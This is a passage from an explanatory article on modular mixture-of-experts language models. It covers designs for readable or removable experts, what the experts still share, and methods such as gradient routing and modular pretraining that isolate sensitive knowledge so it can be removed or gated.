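Here $H(m)$ is the entropy of the experts' average use over a batch, and $H(m \mid x_t)$ is the entropy of the gate's weights for one token. Lowering this loss spreads use more evenly across the experts while concentrating the gate's weights for each token on fewer of them. For further training on one task, they added a loss that concentrates overall use on fewer experts. After training the model this way on Python code, they could delete 40 to 50 percent of its parameters without hurting its results on a set of programming problems.

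They compared this pruning with deleting whole layers, not with pruning an ordinary mixture. When Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce ModuleFormer, it did no better than an ordinary mixture, and its performance fell significantly when fewer than 40 percent of its experts were kept. This may be because the formula doesn't connect the tokens of a document. A gate that always sends "the" to one expert and "of" to another minimizes the loss as long as the overall load is even, so dividing tokens by grammar can give as low a loss as dividing them by subject.

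### Designs for readable experts

Other researchers have tried to make each expert easier to understand, whether or not it can work without the rest. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) starts from the idea that an expert covers unrelated things when a layer has too few experts. Its layers can contain thousands of experts, all available at once, without top-k selection or a balancing loss. Building the experts from shared components keeps the number of weights manageable. Storing 1,000 separate experts, each a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, takes a billion weights, but building them from 500 shared components reduces this to 1.5 million.

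The clearest results come from image classifiers, where experts became more specialized as their number grew. In a layer with 32 experts, one expert processed alligators, limousines and a quilt. With 256 experts, many each handled a single category of image. The researchers confirmed this trend by intervening on experts and observing which classes were affected. They also used the experts to correct a demographic bias in a classifier of celebrity photographs. They trained small language models too, of up to about 100 million parameters, but the only evidence that those experts specialize is a set of examples.

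Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, tried to make the neurons inside the experts easier to interpret. Wide networks in which few neurons are active at a time tend to be easier to interpret, but training them takes a lot of computation, which a mixture of experts reduces. Their model, MoE-X, keeps most neurons in an expert inactive and makes the gate favor experts with the fewest active neurons. On chess and language tasks, it performed about as well as dense models and was significantly more interpretable. Wang, Bhagia and Min point out that this kind of work doesn't ensure that a group of experts can be used by itself.

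### What the experts still share

None of these methods produces experts as independent as those of 1991. BTX averages the attention layers and the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, and all its experts use the result. FlexOlmo's experts rely on the public model's frozen attention and embeddings. ModuleFormer goes further than most by splitting attention into modules too, but those modules still share some matrices. In the multilinear example above, an expert has only 500 numbers of its own, which set how much of each shared component it uses.

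EMO's small groups keep all of the attention layers, the embeddings and the shared expert, of which the shared expert seems to matter least. In a test with *d* fixed at 32 and no further training, a version without a shared expert scored 37.2 on MMLU with 32 experts, while a version with one scored 36.6. Only the full model did better with a shared expert, scoring 33.6 with it and 31.9 without. A developer who wanted as little as possible outside the groups could probably leave it out.

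### Whether a removed ability is gone

EMO's subset results don't show that deleting the mathematics experts would remove the model's mathematical ability, because other experts may have learned it too. EMO's training makes this plausible. Because *d* varies from 8 to 127, a document's pool contains about 67 experts on average. A mathematics document can often train many more experts than the 16 or 32 that the subset test keeps. As future work, Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest switching off groups of experts linked to gambling or adult content in products for children, and restricting access to biomedical groups.

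Another line of research trains models specifically so that knowledge can be removed from them. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to control where a network stores what it learns. When a training example belongs to a chosen category, the method updates only a designated part of the network. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used a version of this to confine knowledge of biology in a model trained on Wikipedia, then removed the part that held it. This gave a better trade-off between losing biology and keeping everything else than filtering biology out of the training data. In a separate experiment with two languages, little of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the remaining weights. The removal also withstood training intended to bring the knowledge back, unlike methods that try to erase knowledge from a finished model.

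Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several removable modules in one model, so that a developer could switch on a sensitive ability for trusted users only. Their conference abstract describes the method as a mixture of experts. They compared a model whose module was off with one that had never seen the sensitive data, which is about the best available standard for judging that an ability is absent. The two matched closely in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and they report that the isolation improved with scale. When only part of the sensitive data was labeled, the method removed the ability far better than filtering did, presumably because a module that has already learned a subject also absorbs much of the unlabeled text about it.

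This comes closer to the containment test than anything in EMO, but it again requires people to decide in advance which knowledge to isolate and to label at least some of it. EMO doesn't need the labels, but it gives no control over which experts learn biology or how many of them do.

All of this work used models far smaller than the current leading ones. FlexOlmo, the largest model trained with any of these methods, has 37 billion parameters, about one seventy-fifth of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. No one appears to have published a result for a frontier model. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the removable modules, calls those results preliminary. The company has not used the method in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.
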